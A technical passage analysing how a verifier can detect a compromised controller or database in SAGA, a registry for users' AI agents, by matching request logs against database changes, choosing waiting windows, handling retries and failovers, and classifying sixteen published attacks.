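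The held-back change still has to meet its deadline, so this attack works only if Alice sends the correction within about one waiting window. A person is unlikely to do that in 100 milliseconds, but a script could. The verifier therefore checks one more rule. If the controller answered one request before a second request about the same agent arrived, the first request's change must also come first in the change log. If the two requests overlapped, their changes can appear in either order. To apply this rule, the verifier needs the arrival and response times from the recorder, and it has to keep recently matched requests for one more window.

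The verifier should also update its reconstructed state in the order the database committed the changes, which may differ from the order in which it found the matches. For comparing contents, only the order of changes to the same row matters, so the verifier can predict the next version of Alice's row without knowing whether a change to Bob's row came before or after.

### The cost in memory

The number of entries waiting at any time is at most the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the waiting window:

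waiting entries ≤ arrivals per second × W.

At 1,000 successful requests per second and a window of 0.1 seconds, the tables would hold up to 100 requests and about as many changes. Most would leave sooner, because their matches arrive well before the deadline.

Uploads of one-time keys take the most memory. Laws and colleagues tested uploads of 10, 100 and 1,000 keys. If a key and its signature take about 100 bytes in total, an upload of 1,000 keys takes 100 kilobytes, and 100 such requests waiting at once would take 10 megabytes. The matching changes might double that, but even a small server has far more memory available. A compromised controller could flood the database with changes that match nothing, but each would still be cleared at its deadline, after 0.1 seconds, and the alarms would be easy to notice.

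Preventing the reuse of old requests can take more storage. If a trusted proxy numbers the requests as they arrive, the verifier only has to remember the highest number it has seen and any gaps still open. If the users' software creates random identifiers instead, an attacker might resend a genuine signed request along with its old change, and the two would match again. To prevent this, the verifier has to remember the identifiers it has already accepted. At 32 bytes each and 1,000 requests per second, they would take up about 2.8 gigabytes a day. If every signed request had to include the time, and the verifier rejected those more than five minutes old, it would only need to keep about 10 megabytes of identifiers.

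The ordered scan is easier to restart because the verifier has to save only its reconstructed state and its position in each log. With the join, it also has to save both tables, all at the same moment. If it saved its position in the request log but lost the table of waiting requests, a change matching one of those requests would look injected when it arrived after the restart.

The extra programming is modest. The two-way comparison by Dai and colleagues took about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each record format. SAGA would need rules for its four protocols instead of record formats, and these would probably be longer because the verifier has to calculate how each request should change the database.

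## Checking answers and permission decisions against reconstructed state

Matching requests to database changes cannot distinguish a wrong refusal from a right one. Suppose Alice's policy allows contact from Bob's agent, but a compromised controller denies the agent's request. Both matching invariants still hold, because a refused request should leave the database unchanged, and this one does. Laws and colleagues carried out this attack by making the access control engine refuse contacts regardless of the policy.

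Matching also misses the attack in which the controller hands over all of an agent's one-time keys but removes only one from the database.

The verifier therefore also has to check the controller's answers against what the database contained when the controller gave them.

### The response invariant

Laws and colleagues add a third invariant for this purpose. Let req(a) be the content of the i-th request a, res(a) the controller's response, and D(i − 1) the state of the database just before that request. R* stands for the response that the protocol prescribes:

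res(a) = R*(D(i − 1), req(a)).

The equals sign is slightly too strict for SAGA, because the controller may answer a permitted contact request with any key in stock. An implementer should treat R* as a set of acceptable responses and check that the actual response is in it.

When agent B asks to contact agent A, three conditions decide the answer:

permitted = (A's policy admits B) ∧ (B has budget left for A) ∧ (A's stock holds a key).

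If all three conditions hold, the response must contain A's stored contact details and exactly one key from the stock. If any condition fails, the response must be a refusal that contains neither. The verifier needs to find only one failed condition to confirm that a refusal was justified.

The invariant also applies to the other protocols, so the verifier can catch a controller that registers an agent under a taken name or rejects a correct passphrase.

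### Six contact requests

The verifier reconstructs the database's state by starting from a snapshot and applying each change in the order the database committed it. Suppose Alice's stock holds keys k1, k2 and k3, and her policy gives Bob's agent a budget of three keys but has no rule that admits Mallory's agent. The table shows the state just before each request.

| Request from | Response | Bob's remaining budget | Alice's stock | Verdict |
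|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bob's agent | k1 | 3 | k1, k2, k3 | Correct |
| 2. Mallory's agent | Refused | 2 | k2, k3 | Correct, because no rule admits it |
| 3. Bob's agent | Refused | 2 | k2, k3 | Wrong, because all three conditions hold |
| 4. Mallory's agent | k2 | 2 | k2, k3 | Wrong, because no rule admits it |
| 5. Bob's agent | k3 | 2 | k3 | Correct |
| 6. Bob's agent | Refused | 1 | None | Correct, because no key is left |

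The verifier has to apply the change from request 4 even though the controller should not have made it. Otherwise k2 would still be in the reconstructed stock at request 6, and the verifier would report a correct refusal as wrong.

A compromised database can cause the same wrong answers. In two of the attacks by Laws and colleagues, the database returns a false policy when the controller reads it, either one that admits everybody or one that blocks everybody. The controller then applies the rules correctly to false data. The stored policy never changes, so the change log contains nothing suspicious, but the verifier detects the wrong answer by checking it against its own copy of the policy.

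Injected and altered policies are harder to check. Suppose the controller adds a rule that admits Mallory's agent, and the agent then uses it. The verifier must include this rule in its reconstructed state to predict the next version of Alice's row, but then the contact looks permitted. The published algorithm leaves an injected rule out of the state, so it would report the contact. It would accept the contact after an altered rule.

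A verifier could avoid this by keeping a second copy of the contact policies and changing it only on genuine requests from owners. It would use this copy to decide who may make contact and the full reconstructed state for everything else. The second copy would give the operator a list of the agents that the false rule let through before the repair. It isn't needed to detect the attack, because the false rule would already have set off an alarm.

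### A response with five keys

Suppose Mallory has tricked Alice into adding Mallory's agent to her contact policy with a budget of one key. Syros and colleagues expect attackers to get into contact policies this way. Alice's stock holds k1 to k5. When Mallory's agent asks for contact, the compromised controller sends all five keys, but removes only k1 from the database and lowers the counter from one to zero.

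The change passes every matching check, and all three conditions for contact hold. The attack breaks only the rule that a response contains exactly one key.

Mallory's agent can use each key to get another access control token. If a token allows 50 requests, the agent can make 250 without returning to the controller for permission.

Reinstalling the controller doesn't take these keys back. The database still lists k2 to k5 as unused, so an honest controller might later give k2 to Bob's agent. The verifier should mark the four keys as exposed and tell Alice to delete their secret halves from her device and upload replacements.

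Laws and colleagues describe the verifier as checking whether the response fits the database state, but their printed algorithm has no separate step for this. The algorithm's comparison of a request with its change may include the response, since each log entry holds both the request and the response, but the listing doesn't specify this. An implementer who checked only whether the controller answered "success" or "denied" would miss the extra keys. They would also miss a key inside a response marked "denied", because the refusal is correct and the database doesn't change.

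### Starting state and fixed rules

The check is reliable only if its starting state is correct. If the snapshot shows that Bob's agent has three contacts remaining when it has none, a correct refusal will raise an alarm, and the error will persist until somebody resets the counter. Tan and colleagues avoid repeated snapshots by having each audit produce the starting state for the next. If there is a gap between audits, their verifier has to download the server's data and trust it.

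The rules also have to be deterministic, so that a given request and state always lead to the same set of acceptable answers. Suppose Bob's agent has used seven of its fifteen keys when Alice lowers the budget to five. The agent has eight contacts left if the change affects only future counters, five if the counter restarts, and none if the seven earlier contacts count against the new budget. Any of these rules would work, but the verifier has to use the one in the deployed code.

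Some answers depend on more than the request and the database. Whether a certificate has expired depends on the time, and whether a user may register depends on the outside identity service. The verifier needs a record of these inputs, but a compromised controller could falsify any record it supplied. Tan and colleagues accept the server's own reports of the time and check that the reported times never decrease, but they concede that they can't give rigorous guarantees for such checks. SAGA's verifier can use the recorder's clock instead.

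### A budget of one and two simultaneous requests

Suppose Bob's agent has one contact left and is working on two tasks, each of which needs Alice's agent. It sends request r1 and, two milliseconds later, request r2. The controller handles several requests at once and happens to finish r2 first. It correctly answers r2 with a key, lowers the counter to zero, and then correctly refuses r1.

A verifier that processed requests in order of arrival would compute a key for r1 and a refusal for r2, so both real answers would look false. The published algorithm raises only one false alarm, because it updates the state only with changes that the database made. The alarm occurs when it reaches the refusal of r1 while the reconstructed state still shows a budget of one.

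To avoid this, the verifier should ask whether any possible order explains the answers. Assuming that Alice's stock holds enough keys, there are four combinations:

| Answer to r1 | Answer to r2 | Order that explains both |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Refused | r1 first |
| Refused | Key | r2 first |
| Key | Key | None |
| Refused | Refused | None |

If the controller had answered r1 before r2 arrived, only the combination in the top row would be correct. An ordinary programming error can produce two keys, if the controller reads the counter for both requests before lowering it for either. The verifier should still raise an alarm, because Alice allowed one contact and Bob's agent got two.

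Trying every order would soon become impractical, since ten simultaneous requests have more than 3.6 million. Fortunately, the change log already gives the order of the permitted contacts. The verifier only has to find a place for each refusal, which leaves no change of its own. Assuming that an honest controller answers a successful request only after its change commits, the recorded times limit where a refusal can go:

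1. It comes after the changes of all requests that the controller answered before the refused request arrived.
2. It comes before the changes of all requests that arrived after the refusal.
3. The refusal is correct if at least one of the three conditions failed at some point between these limits.

In Bob's case, the verifier can place the refusal of r1 after the change for r2, when the budget is zero, so it accepts the refusal. The verifier has to wait one window before judging a refusal, in case the change that explains it hasn't arrived yet, and keep recent versions of the state for that long.

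This tolerance lets a compromised controller favour some agents over others. If Alice's stock holds one key and the agents of Bob and Mallory ask for it at the same time, the controller can always give it to Mallory's, and both answers will be correct for some order of the requests. Tan and colleagues describe a similar problem with a server that runs a lottery. The server could delay its responses until it had several entries, then order them so that a favoured one won. They assume that the server can't make clients send spurious requests, but Mallory may control some agents as well as the controller, and she could time their requests to overlap with Bob's. Limiting how long the controller may take to answer would reduce the overlap but not remove it.

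### Replaying a machine's log

Researchers checked servers' answers against reconstructed state well before SAGA. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a method for networks in which no trusted party records the traffic. Each machine keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives, and every message it sends includes a signed commitment to that log. Other machines, called witnesses, fetch the log, load an earlier snapshot into their own copy of the program, feed it the logged inputs and compare its outputs with the logged ones.

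Their example resembles SAGA's budgets. A server with ten units of storage to lend grants five to one client, then eight to another before the first has returned any. Each client receives what it asked for, so neither can detect the fault alone. A witness that replays both requests finds that only five units remained when the server granted eight.

The method needs at least one honest machine among the server and its witnesses, and it reveals only faults that affect an honest machine. Two dishonest machines can hide a message that passed between them. The controller could therefore omit the four extra keys from its log if Mallory's agent didn't report them, and the witnesses would find nothing until the agent used one of the keys. SAGA's trusted recorder captures the keys as they leave the controller.

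PeerReview requires deterministic programs, so it needs a rule for simultaneous requests. The programmer can force jobs to finish in the order they started, which slows the program somewhat, or log the order in which they finish and replay them in that order. With the second method, the witnesses would replay r2 before r1 and reach the same answers as the controller.

The main drawback is that every witness repeats all of the work. When Haeberlen and colleagues gave each of four file servers two witnesses, throughput fell to about a third, because each server also had to check two others. Postponing the checks to quiet periods restored nearly all of the throughput during short bursts. Signatures raised the average round trip for an empty request from 0.08 to 1.6 milliseconds, which hardly matters over long distances. In an email system with five witnesses per machine, traffic rose from 18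 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

*FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) later extended this kind of accountability to networks with selfish machines. Accountable Virtual Machines, a 2010 system, replayed a whole virtual machine and checked its log against the real network messages. According to Tan and colleagues, it ran only on single-core servers and did nothing to speed up the replay.

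### Running the program again

Tan and colleagues addressed both speed and concurrency. Their verifier receives the trusted record of requests and responses, along with the server's own untrusted log of database operations. It uses this log to help rerun the recorded requests.

When the program reads from the database during the rerun, the verifier gives it the value from the latest earlier write in the server's log. The verifier checks that write when the rerun reaches the request that made it, and if any write turns out to be false, the whole audit fails. The verifier can't use the values that the server reports having read, because a compromised controller could refuse Bob's request and report that it had read a counter of zero. A rerun with zero would also end in a refusal, so the audit would miss the false value.

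The verifier also checks that the logged operations could have happened in some order. It builds a graph with a node for every request, response and operation, and an arrow from one node to another wherever the first must have come earlier. The arrows come from the recorded times, the order of steps in the program and the server's log. If the arrows form a loop, no order is possible and the verifier rejects the log.

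In one example, two values start at zero. Each of two simultaneous requests sets one value to 1 and then reads the other. The requests may return 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1, but never 0 and 0, because whichever request reads last must see the other's 1. A server could write a log that seems to justify 0 and 0 if the verifier checks each value separately, but a graph of the order of all the operations would contain a loop.

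To save work, the verifier groups requests that take the same path through the program and runs their identical steps once. Tan and colleagues tested this on a wiki, a forum and a conference review site, with 20,000 to 52,000 requests each. The audit used 5.6 to 10.9 times less processor time than an estimate for running every request again. The verifier needed 9% to 18% of the server's processing capacity and a full copy of its database. The server's own processor use rose by 5% to 9%, and its throughput fell by 11% to 18%, partly because the method needs a stricter database setting. These figures probably wouldn't apply to a service whose requests had less in common.

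The method was built for PHP, a language for web pages. *Efficient Auditing of Event-driven Web Applications* (Tzialla, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a new replay algorithm for Node.js, whose programs handle requests as a series of events.

If the verifier runs the program again, the implementer doesn't have to write out R* for every kind of request, which would be a lot of work for a wiki. But rerunning shows only that the server ran the program it was given, and the program may be wrong. Suppose SAGA's code reads Bob's counter in one database operation and lowers it in another. Two simultaneous requests could then both receive a key even if the budget allows only one, and the audit would accept this because the program can produce that result. A verifier that applies Alice's policy directly would reject it. SAGA's contact rule has only three conditions, so writing them out separately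 is probably worth the effort.

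## Telling attacks from delays, retries and other writers

Requests and changes can fail to match even when there is no attack. A change may still be on its way to the verifier, a client may have sent the same request twice, or an administrator may have edited the database by hand. The verifier can resolve a late change by waiting a little longer, but it needs separate rules for duplicate requests and manual edits.

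### Choosing the waiting window

If the waiting window W is too short, the verifier reports honest changes as suppressed because they arrive late. If it is too long, an attacker has more time before anyone notices. Laws and colleagues set W from ε, the rate of false alarms that the operator will tolerate. They assume that the delay between the two logs follows a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the delay follows the ordinary bell curve. The false-alarm rate FP and the window are then

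FP(W) = 1 − F(W; μ, σ)

W = F⁻¹(1 − ε; μ, σ),

where F(W; μ, σ) is the share of delays no longer than W, and F⁻¹ is the inverse of F.

Both parameters are on the logarithmic scale: μ is the mean of the delay's natural logarithm, and σ is the standard deviation of that logarithm. Laws and colleagues describe them as the mean and standard deviation of the delay itself, which the standard log-normal function doesn't accept. An operator who has measured a mean delay M and a standard deviation S has to convert them first:

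σ² = ln(1 + S²/M²)

μ = ln M − σ²/2.

Suppose the median delay is 70 milliseconds and σ is 0.1, so that about two-thirds of delays fall between 63 and 77 milliseconds. Then μ = ln 70 = 4.248. On a bell curve, one value in a million lies more than 4.753 standard deviations above the mean, so a false-alarm rate of one in a million needs

W = e^(4.248 + 4.753 × 0.1) ≈ 113 ms.

One in a million sounds negligible, but 1,000 successful requests a second add up to 86.4 million a day, and 86 of them would set off false alarms. An operator who reinstalled the controller after each one would do so every 17 minutes. On paper, a slightly longer window solves the problem:

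| Window | False alarms at 1,000 requests a second |
|---|---|
| 100 ms | About 15,600 a day |
| 113 ms | 86 a day |
| 122 ms | About 1 a day |
| 135 ms | About 1 a year |

If somebody enters the mean and standard deviation in seconds without converting them to the logarithmic scale, the formula returns a window of about 1.1 seconds. This is ten times too long but looks reasonable, so the mistake is easy to miss. The same mistake in milliseconds is obvious because it gives a window longer than the age of the universe.

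Laws and colleagues fitted the distribution to round-trip times on Amazon's cloud. They placed the controller and verifier on the US East Coast and considered databases on the West Coast, in Europe and in Asia. For the two US coasts they chose a window of 100 milliseconds, which they expected to remove practically all false alarms. That may be right for their measurements, but small changes in the round-trip times can greatly change the number of false alarms. With a median of 60 milliseconds instead of 70, the 100-millisecond window in the example would produce 14 false alarms a day instead of 15,600.

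Their detection experiment ran in containers on one machine, and they don't report how many false alarms it produced. Round-trip times also don't include the time a database entry waits for the verifier to collect it. If the verifier collects entries every 50 milliseconds, an entry can wait almost that long, and W has to allow for this.

### Stalls that the model leaves out

The formula relies on the far end of the curve, where an operator has the fewest measurements. For *Cloudy Forecast*, Hilyard, Cui and colleagues (2023) collected an unusually large number of measurements by having virtual machines on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds exchange messages 100 times a second for six hours.

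Round trips between Amazon machines in the same zone averaged about 0.26 milliseconds, and 99.99% took no more than 0.77 milliseconds. A log-normal curve fitted to those two figures (treating the average as the median) predicts that 99.999% would take no more than 0.9 milliseconds, but the measured figure was 491 milliseconds. If one entry in 100,000 reached SAGA's verifier that late, the verifier would raise 864 false alarms a day at 1,000 requests a second. Lengthening W from 113 to 400 milliseconds would not prevent any of them.

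Long delays also come in bursts. In one round, an Amazon machine recorded the same 833-millisecond delay for all its peers, including those in other regions. A stall like that in the database's log would set off about 800 false alarms in under a second. In a run on Microsoft's cloud, round trips between one machine in the East and one in the West took more than four seconds for several minutes, while both machines communicated normally with the others. Hilyard and colleagues warn against generalizing from a few runs on one type of machine per cloud, but even a few such stalls make the formula's tiny error rates unrealistic.

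When a round needed replies from only two of three machines, its 99.999th-percentile delay on Amazon's cloud fell from 491 to 0.85 milliseconds, because one slow machine no longer held it up. A verifier should wait for all three copies to catch a leader that returns false data, but it then loses this benefit. It could use two deadlines to avoid this problem. Two matching copies within W would be enough to avoid an alarm for a suppressed action, and the third copy could have several seconds to match.

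### Leader elections

When a database's leader fails, the other replicas detect the failure only after a timeout, and then they elect a new leader. Most requests caught in the interruption cause no false alarm, because an honest controller reports success only after the change commits, so a late commit also delays the report.

Changes that the leader committed just before it failed are difficult to check. Suppose the leader of a three-replica group stores Alice's revocation, receives confirmation from follower 1, reports success and crashes. The verifier needs at least two copies but can now read only the one on follower 1. It has to wait until the replicas elect a new leader and that leader copies the entry to follower 2.

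The length of the wait depends mainly on the timeout. etcd's *Tuning*, a guide to a widely used Raft database, gives a default of one second and recommends at least ten times the round trip between machines. Shiozaki and Nakamura (2025), in *Dynamic Tuning of Election Parameters for Timely Leader Failover*, made etcd's leader fail 1,000 times in a group of five with round trips of 100 milliseconds. *LeaseGuard* (2025) simulates a version of Raft with leases, periods when a leader may answer reads without consulting the others. In the basic form of leases, a new leader has to wait for the old lease to expire. RethinkDB's *System tables* gives that database's default timeout, and Jepsen's *RethinkDB 2.1.5* (2016) reports tests with a shorter one. MongoDB publishes a typical figure for its own replicated database.

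| System | Timeout | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Raft with leases, simulated in *LeaseGuard* | 0.5 s | 0.5 s to elect a leader, 1 s until it can serve requests |
| etcd, tested by Shiozaki and Nakamura | 1 s | 1.4 s on average |
| RethinkDB, tested by Jepsen with network splits | 2 s | About 2.5 s |
| MongoDB | Default settings | Median normally no more than 12 s |
| RethinkDB | 10 s (default) | More than 10 s |

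All of these are far longer than 100 milliseconds. Jepsen found that RethinkDB recovered reliably within about ten seconds after its timeout, which suggests recovery can take up to 20 seconds at the default setting. According to RethinkDB's *Failover*, a failed primary that comes back online takes over again, so one crash may cause two interruptions. If two servers lose contact with each other but a third can still reach both, RethinkDB may not choose a new primary, in which case no window is long enough. Elections can also happen without a crash. The etcd project warns that other programs using the disk can slow a leader until it misses its heartbeats, the regular messages that show it is still running.

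Shortening the election timeout can cause unnecessary elections. Shiozaki and Nakamura set the timeout to 100 milliseconds while gradually raising the round-trip time from 50 to 200 milliseconds and lowering it again. The replicas kept starting elections and spent about 15 minutes without a leader, though none of them had failed.

A better approach is to keep W short and extend the deadlines only during an election, which the verifier can detect from the rising term number in the replicas' files. The extension needs a limit, because a compromised leader can trigger an election by stopping its heartbeats. Frequent elections should raise a separate alarm.

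The operator can also respond in two stages. If a change is missing after W, the verifier marks it as late and the operator pauses the affected agent, which is easy to undo. If the change is still missing after perhaps 20 seconds, the operator reinstalls the controller. The verifier has to keep the request until this second deadline. If it deletes the request at W, a late change will have no matching request and will set off another false alarm, this time for an injected action.

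### Retries

Suppose Bob's agent asks to contact Alice's agent, but the connection drops before the one-time key arrives, so Bob's software tries again. The controller treats the retry as a new request and issues another key, so the counter has dropped from 15 to 13. The logs match, but Bob has lost a contact. A retry of Alice's revocation may return "success" without changing anything, and the verifier then reports it as a suppressed action.

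Payment companies have the same problem, since a retry could charge a customer twice. Stripe has clients attach an idempotency key, a random value that identifies the operation. Its server saves the response to the first request with a given key and returns it to every retry, even if it was a server error. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells clients to keep both the key and the request's parameters when they retry, and warns that a new key can start a second operation. *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* explains that Stripe's Ruby library retries automatically, waiting longer each time and varying the wait at random so that clients don't all retry at once.

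In SAGA, a retry would keep the same idempotency key, but the proxy would normally create a new action identifier for it. The proxy could instead derive the identifier from the sender and the idempotency key, and number each attempt separately. The verifier would then treat all attempts as one action, with one change in the database. All attempts must have the same contents, and every response that repeats the result must match the original. Bob's retry gets the same one-time key again, so the check on responses has to allow a repeated key that is no longer in Alice's stock.

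The controller and the verifier must keep idempotency keys for the same length of time. If the controller deletes a key before the verifier does, it will treat a late retry as a new request and make a second change, which the verifier will report as injected.

A compromised controller could also exploit saved errors by answering Alice's revocation with a server error and repeating that error for every retry, as Stripe's rule prescribes. Alice would at least know that the revocation had failed, but the published monitoring algorithm checks only successes and refusals, so it would not raise an alarm. The verifier should therefore also report persistent errors.

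### Timeouts with an unknown outcome

A change can commit without the controller receiving confirmation. If the database's leader stores Alice's revocation and crashes before answering, the controller can report only a timeout. The verifier then finds a change with no successful request and reports an injected action. If the leader had crashed before storing the revocation, the controller would report the same timeout, but there would be no change. Shopify, an e-commerce company, describes the same uncertainty for payments, where a client without idempotency can't determine after a timeout whether the payment went through.

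RethinkDB's error codes distinguish writes that failed from writes that may have succeeded. The controller's response should preserve this distinction so that the verifier can determine how many changes to expect.

| What the recorder saw | Changes the verifier should accept |
|---|---|
| Success, and the request should alter the data | Exactly one |
| Success, but the data already had the requested values | None, or one that only records the identifier |
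| Refusal | None |
| Timeout or unclear error | None or one, until the request expires |
| Retry of an earlier request | No more than the original request allows |

The verifier can work out from its reconstructed state whether the data already had the requested values.

A request with an unknown outcome needs an expiry time because it can take effect very late. Jepsen's tests had to treat such operations as ones that might happen "now, or in five years". A compromised controller could exploit this. Suppose Alice asks to admit Mallory's agent, is told that the request timed out, and then learns that Mallory is malicious. A month later, the controller applies the change under the original request's identifier. Without an expiry time, the verifier would accept the change.

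The client's software can usually get a definite answer sooner if it keeps retrying with the same idempotency key. Retrying is already normal practice. *Response Time and Availability Study of RAFT Consensus* (2019), for example, describes a client that times out and repeats its request when the leader fails during an update.

### Storing the identifier with the change

If the controller writes a change and then writes its action identifier separately, a crash between the two writes leaves a change that the verifier can't match to a logged action. The verifier will report an injected action, and perhaps a suppressed one too, even though there was no attack.

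A transaction is a group of writes that the database carries out completely or not at all, so a change and its identifier always appear together if they are written in the same transaction. *Implementing Stripe-like Idempotency Keys in Postgres* notes that safe retries are easier to build when a request changes only local data in a database with full transactions. SAGA's user registration also calls an outside identity service, and the database can't undo that call if the registration fails.

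In RethinkDB, only a change to a single document, its equivalent of a row, is certain to happen completely or not at all, so the controller has to store the identifier in the same document as the data it changes. An agent's key stock and access counters should also share a document. Otherwise a crash could leave a key removed but the counter not lowered, and the verifier would report an altered action. To delete an agent, the controller should mark its document as deleted instead of removing it, since a removed document can't hold an identifier.

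This doesn't help if one request has to change several documents. Suppose a later version of SAGA let Alice revoke all twenty of her agents at once. A crash might leave seven revoked and thirteen active. The verifier would have to determine from its reconstructed state that the request should produce twenty changes with the same identifier. A retry should revoke the remaining thirteen agents under that identifier.

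A transaction protects only against accidents, not against a controller that deliberately writes a false change.

### Triggers, scheduled jobs, migrations and administrators

The reverse invariant assumes that every change in the database comes from a client's request through the controller. This is reasonable for a test system, but a service that has run for a few years usually has other legitimate writers.

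A trigger is a rule inside the database that makes a further change whenever a certain kind of change occurs. RethinkDB has a similar feature called a write hook, a function that it applies to writes on a table. If a hook added the current time to every agent's document, the stored document would differ from the one the verifier had calculated. Scheduled jobs might delete old access counters at night. In a migration, developers change the layout of the data. Adding a field to all 50,000 agents, for example, would set off 50,000 alarms. Administrators also make corrections by hand. Removing a registration that a compromised controller had corrupted would look like an injected action.

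It helps to give each writer its own database account. RethinkDB lets an operator grant write permission for the whole system, one database or one table, so the nightly job's account could be barred from writing to the user table. If the change log also records which account made each change, the verifier can apply the rules for that account. A compromised controller would need the nightly job's password to pose as that job, so the operator should keep the password on another machine.

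These permissions cannot be set for individual fields, so a job that resets access counters in the agent table could also rewrite Alice's contact policy. Moving the counters to a separate table would prevent this, but a key and its counter would then be in different documents and could no longer be updated in a single write. It is probably better to keep the counters in the agent table and have the verifier check what the job does.

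To check changes made by other writers, the verifier needs a registered request log for each one. Before a job or migration runs, it records an identifier, the account, the approver and the expected change in a log that the controller can't write to. For the migration, the expected change could be a rule such as "add the field 'region' with the value 'unknown' and leave everything else unchanged". The verifier applies the rule to its own copy and compares all 50,000 documents. It can handle a trigger by including the trigger's effect in the change it calculates for each request. Administrators can make corrections through a tool that creates the log entry for them.

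If an administrator makes an emergency repair to the database without registering the change, the verifier should raise an alarm, because it cannot tell the repair from an attack. A colleague can confirm the change afterwards. A dishonest administrator could also register a harmful change properly, so the operator might require a second person to approve any edit to a contact policy.

The verifier should also watch for new triggers and accounts, since an attacker could use a trigger to add Mallory's agent to every new policy. RethinkDB keeps this information in system tables, which it stores differently from ordinary tables and lets only its administrator account read. The verifier would need that account, or the operator would have to supply the information some other way.

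If the verifier ignores the maintenance account, or its alarms are switched off during a migration, an attacker who knows of the gap can exploit it, as with the exemptions in the comparison by Dai and colleagues. With a stolen maintenance password, Mallory could add a contact rule without raising an alarm. A person reviewing 50,000 expected changes would probably miss one extra rule, but a verifier that compared every document with the registered migration would find it.

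### Exploiting the window and the alarms

A compromised controller can delay changes without exceeding the window. For example, it could report that Alice's revocation succeeded and commit the change 90 milliseconds later. This gains the attacker little if the verifier also checks the order of requests about the same agent, as it should. A fixed 20-second window, chosen to cover RethinkDB's failovers, would help the attacker much more. An injected rule could stand for 20 seconds before the alarm, long enough for Mallory's agent to collect a key and perhaps get its first answer from Bob's agent.

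Mallory can also try to make the alarms useless by triggering false ones. Mallory can send duplicate requests or break connections halfway through without controlling any part of SAGA, and with one compromised database replica may also be able to force repeated elections. If the operator reinstalls the controller after every alarm, Mallory can keep the service down. If the operator lengthens the window or stops reading the alarms, a real attack is more likely to succeed.

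The danger is greatest for attacks on a single request. In the detection experiment by Laws and colleagues, the malicious controller corrupted messages with a probability of 0.3. At 1,000 requests a second, that would produce about 300 alarms every second, too many to mistake for network delays. But 86 false alarms a day come to more than 31,000 a year, and one suppressed revocation among them would be easy to dismiss. Setting a threshold, such as ten alarms a minute, would make this worse because a patient attacker could stay below it.

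It is safer to follow up each mismatch until the missing entry appears or the longer deadline passes. This separates late changes from suppressed ones, which never arrive. A controller could still hold back a revocation for several seconds but release it before the deadline, so the verifier should also keep statistics on late changes. A slow network should delay revocations and key uploads about equally, so if only revocations arrive late, the operator has good reason to suspect the controller.

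## Which attacks the checks reveal and which component is at fault

Laws and colleagues carried out sixteen attacks on SAGA. Seven came from the protocol manager (the part of the controller that handles messages), two from the access control engine (which decides who may contact whom), and seven from the database. The researchers describe each attack but don't say which check would reveal it. The table's entries are inferred from the definitions of the four checks, assuming that both logs are complete and that the verifier can read what the database really stores. The checks look for a missing change (a suppressed action), an unexplained change (an injected action), altered content, and a wrong answer or permission.

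| Component | What it does | Effect | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol manager | Changes a new user's password | The user can't log in | Altered content |
| Protocol manager | Skips the check that a new user is human | Nobody can trace the user's agents to a real person | None |
| Protocol manager | Copies a new user's email address and password | A thief can log in as the user | None |
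| Protocol manager | Drops a request to revoke or change an agent, and reports success | The old settings stay in force | Missing change |
| Protocol manager | Hands over all of an agent's one-time keys | The recipient can open more contacts without asking | Wrong answer or permission |
| Protocol manager | Changes a new agent's contact policy | The wrong agents get in, or the right ones don't | Altered content |
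| Protocol manager | Moves an access counter too far | An agent uses up its contacts early | Altered content |
| Access control engine | Permits a contact regardless of the policy | A forbidden agent gets in | Wrong answer or permission |
| Access control engine | Refuses a contact regardless of the policy | A permitted agent stays out | Wrong answer or permission |
| Database | Discards a user's registration and reports success | The user can't log in | Missing change |
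| Database | Copies a user's email address | The user may receive targeted phishing | None |
| Database | Applies a policy update to a different agent | The intended agent keeps its old policy | Altered content |
| Database | Returns a false policy that admits everybody | A forbidden agent gets in | Wrong answer or permission |
| Database | Returns a false policy that blocks everybody | A permitted agent stays out | Wrong answer or permission |
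| Database | Copies a new agent's one-time keys and contact details | A thief can try to contact the agent directly | None |
| Database | Deletes a new agent's one-time keys before storing its record | Nobody can contact the agent | Altered content |

The checks reveal twelve of the sixteen attacks. No attack in the table shows up as an unexplained change, but the misdirected policy update would if the database stored it on the wrong agent without its action identifier. The verifier would then report a missing change for the agent the owner named and an unexplained change for the other agent.

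Some of these results depend on how the verifier reads the database. A compromised replica might log the correct policy update and then apply it to the wrong row of its tables. The change log would look right, so the verifier should also periodically compare its reconstructed state with each replica's tables. The false policies are harder to catch if the verifier queries the database, as in Laws and colleagues' experiment. If the database gave the verifier the same false policy it gave the controller, the wrong permission would look correct.

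The attacks in that experiment did not include skipped identity checks. They presumably did not include data theft either, since the verifier caught every attack and the checks can't detect theft. Laws and colleagues count only two of the sixteen attacks as breaches of confidentiality. They class copying one-time keys as a breach of integrity because its main danger is unauthorized contact, but the verifier can't detect it, just as it can't detect the copying of passwords.

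The skipped identity check is the easiest of the four gaps to close. If the operator also records the controller's traffic with the identity service, the verifier can look for one successful identity check per registration. It would then find registrations made without contacting the service and those made despite a failed check. The check has to name the same person as the registration. Otherwise the controller could have one real person verified and use the result for ten accounts.

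### A lost revocation, worked both ways

When Alice's revocation goes missing, the request log contains her request and the answer "success", but the change log has no entry for it. The controller may never have forwarded the revocation, or the database may have discarded it. Each log would be the same in either case, so the verifier can detect the attack but can't identify the component at fault.

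Laws and colleagues suggest also recording the traffic between the controller and the database. They treat the recording as optional because the verifier uses it only after an alarm.

| Record | The controller dropped the revocation | The database discarded the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Request log | Revocation, answered "success" | Revocation, answered "success" |
| Traffic from controller to database | No write for this request | A write that marks the agent as revoked |
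| Traffic from database to controller | Nothing about this request | Confirmation that the write succeeded |
| Change log | No change | No change |

The confirmation matters as much as the write. If the controller sends the write but the database returns an error or doesn't answer, perhaps because it crashed, an honest controller would report an error or a timeout to Alice. If the controller reports "success" instead, it is at fault, whatever happened to the database.

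The verifier can trace altered content the same way, by finding where the content changes. If Alice sets Bob's budget to 5 and the controller writes 5, but the stored row contains 50, the database is at fault. If the controller writes 50, the controller is at fault.

To trace a wrong permission to a component, the record has to include what the controller read. If the controller admits Mallory's agent after the database returned Alice's real policy, the controller is at fault. If the database returned a policy that admits everybody, the controller applied the rules correctly to false data. The traffic does not show whether the protocol manager or the access control engine was at fault, but this hardly matters in practice because both belong to the same service and the operator would reinstall them together.

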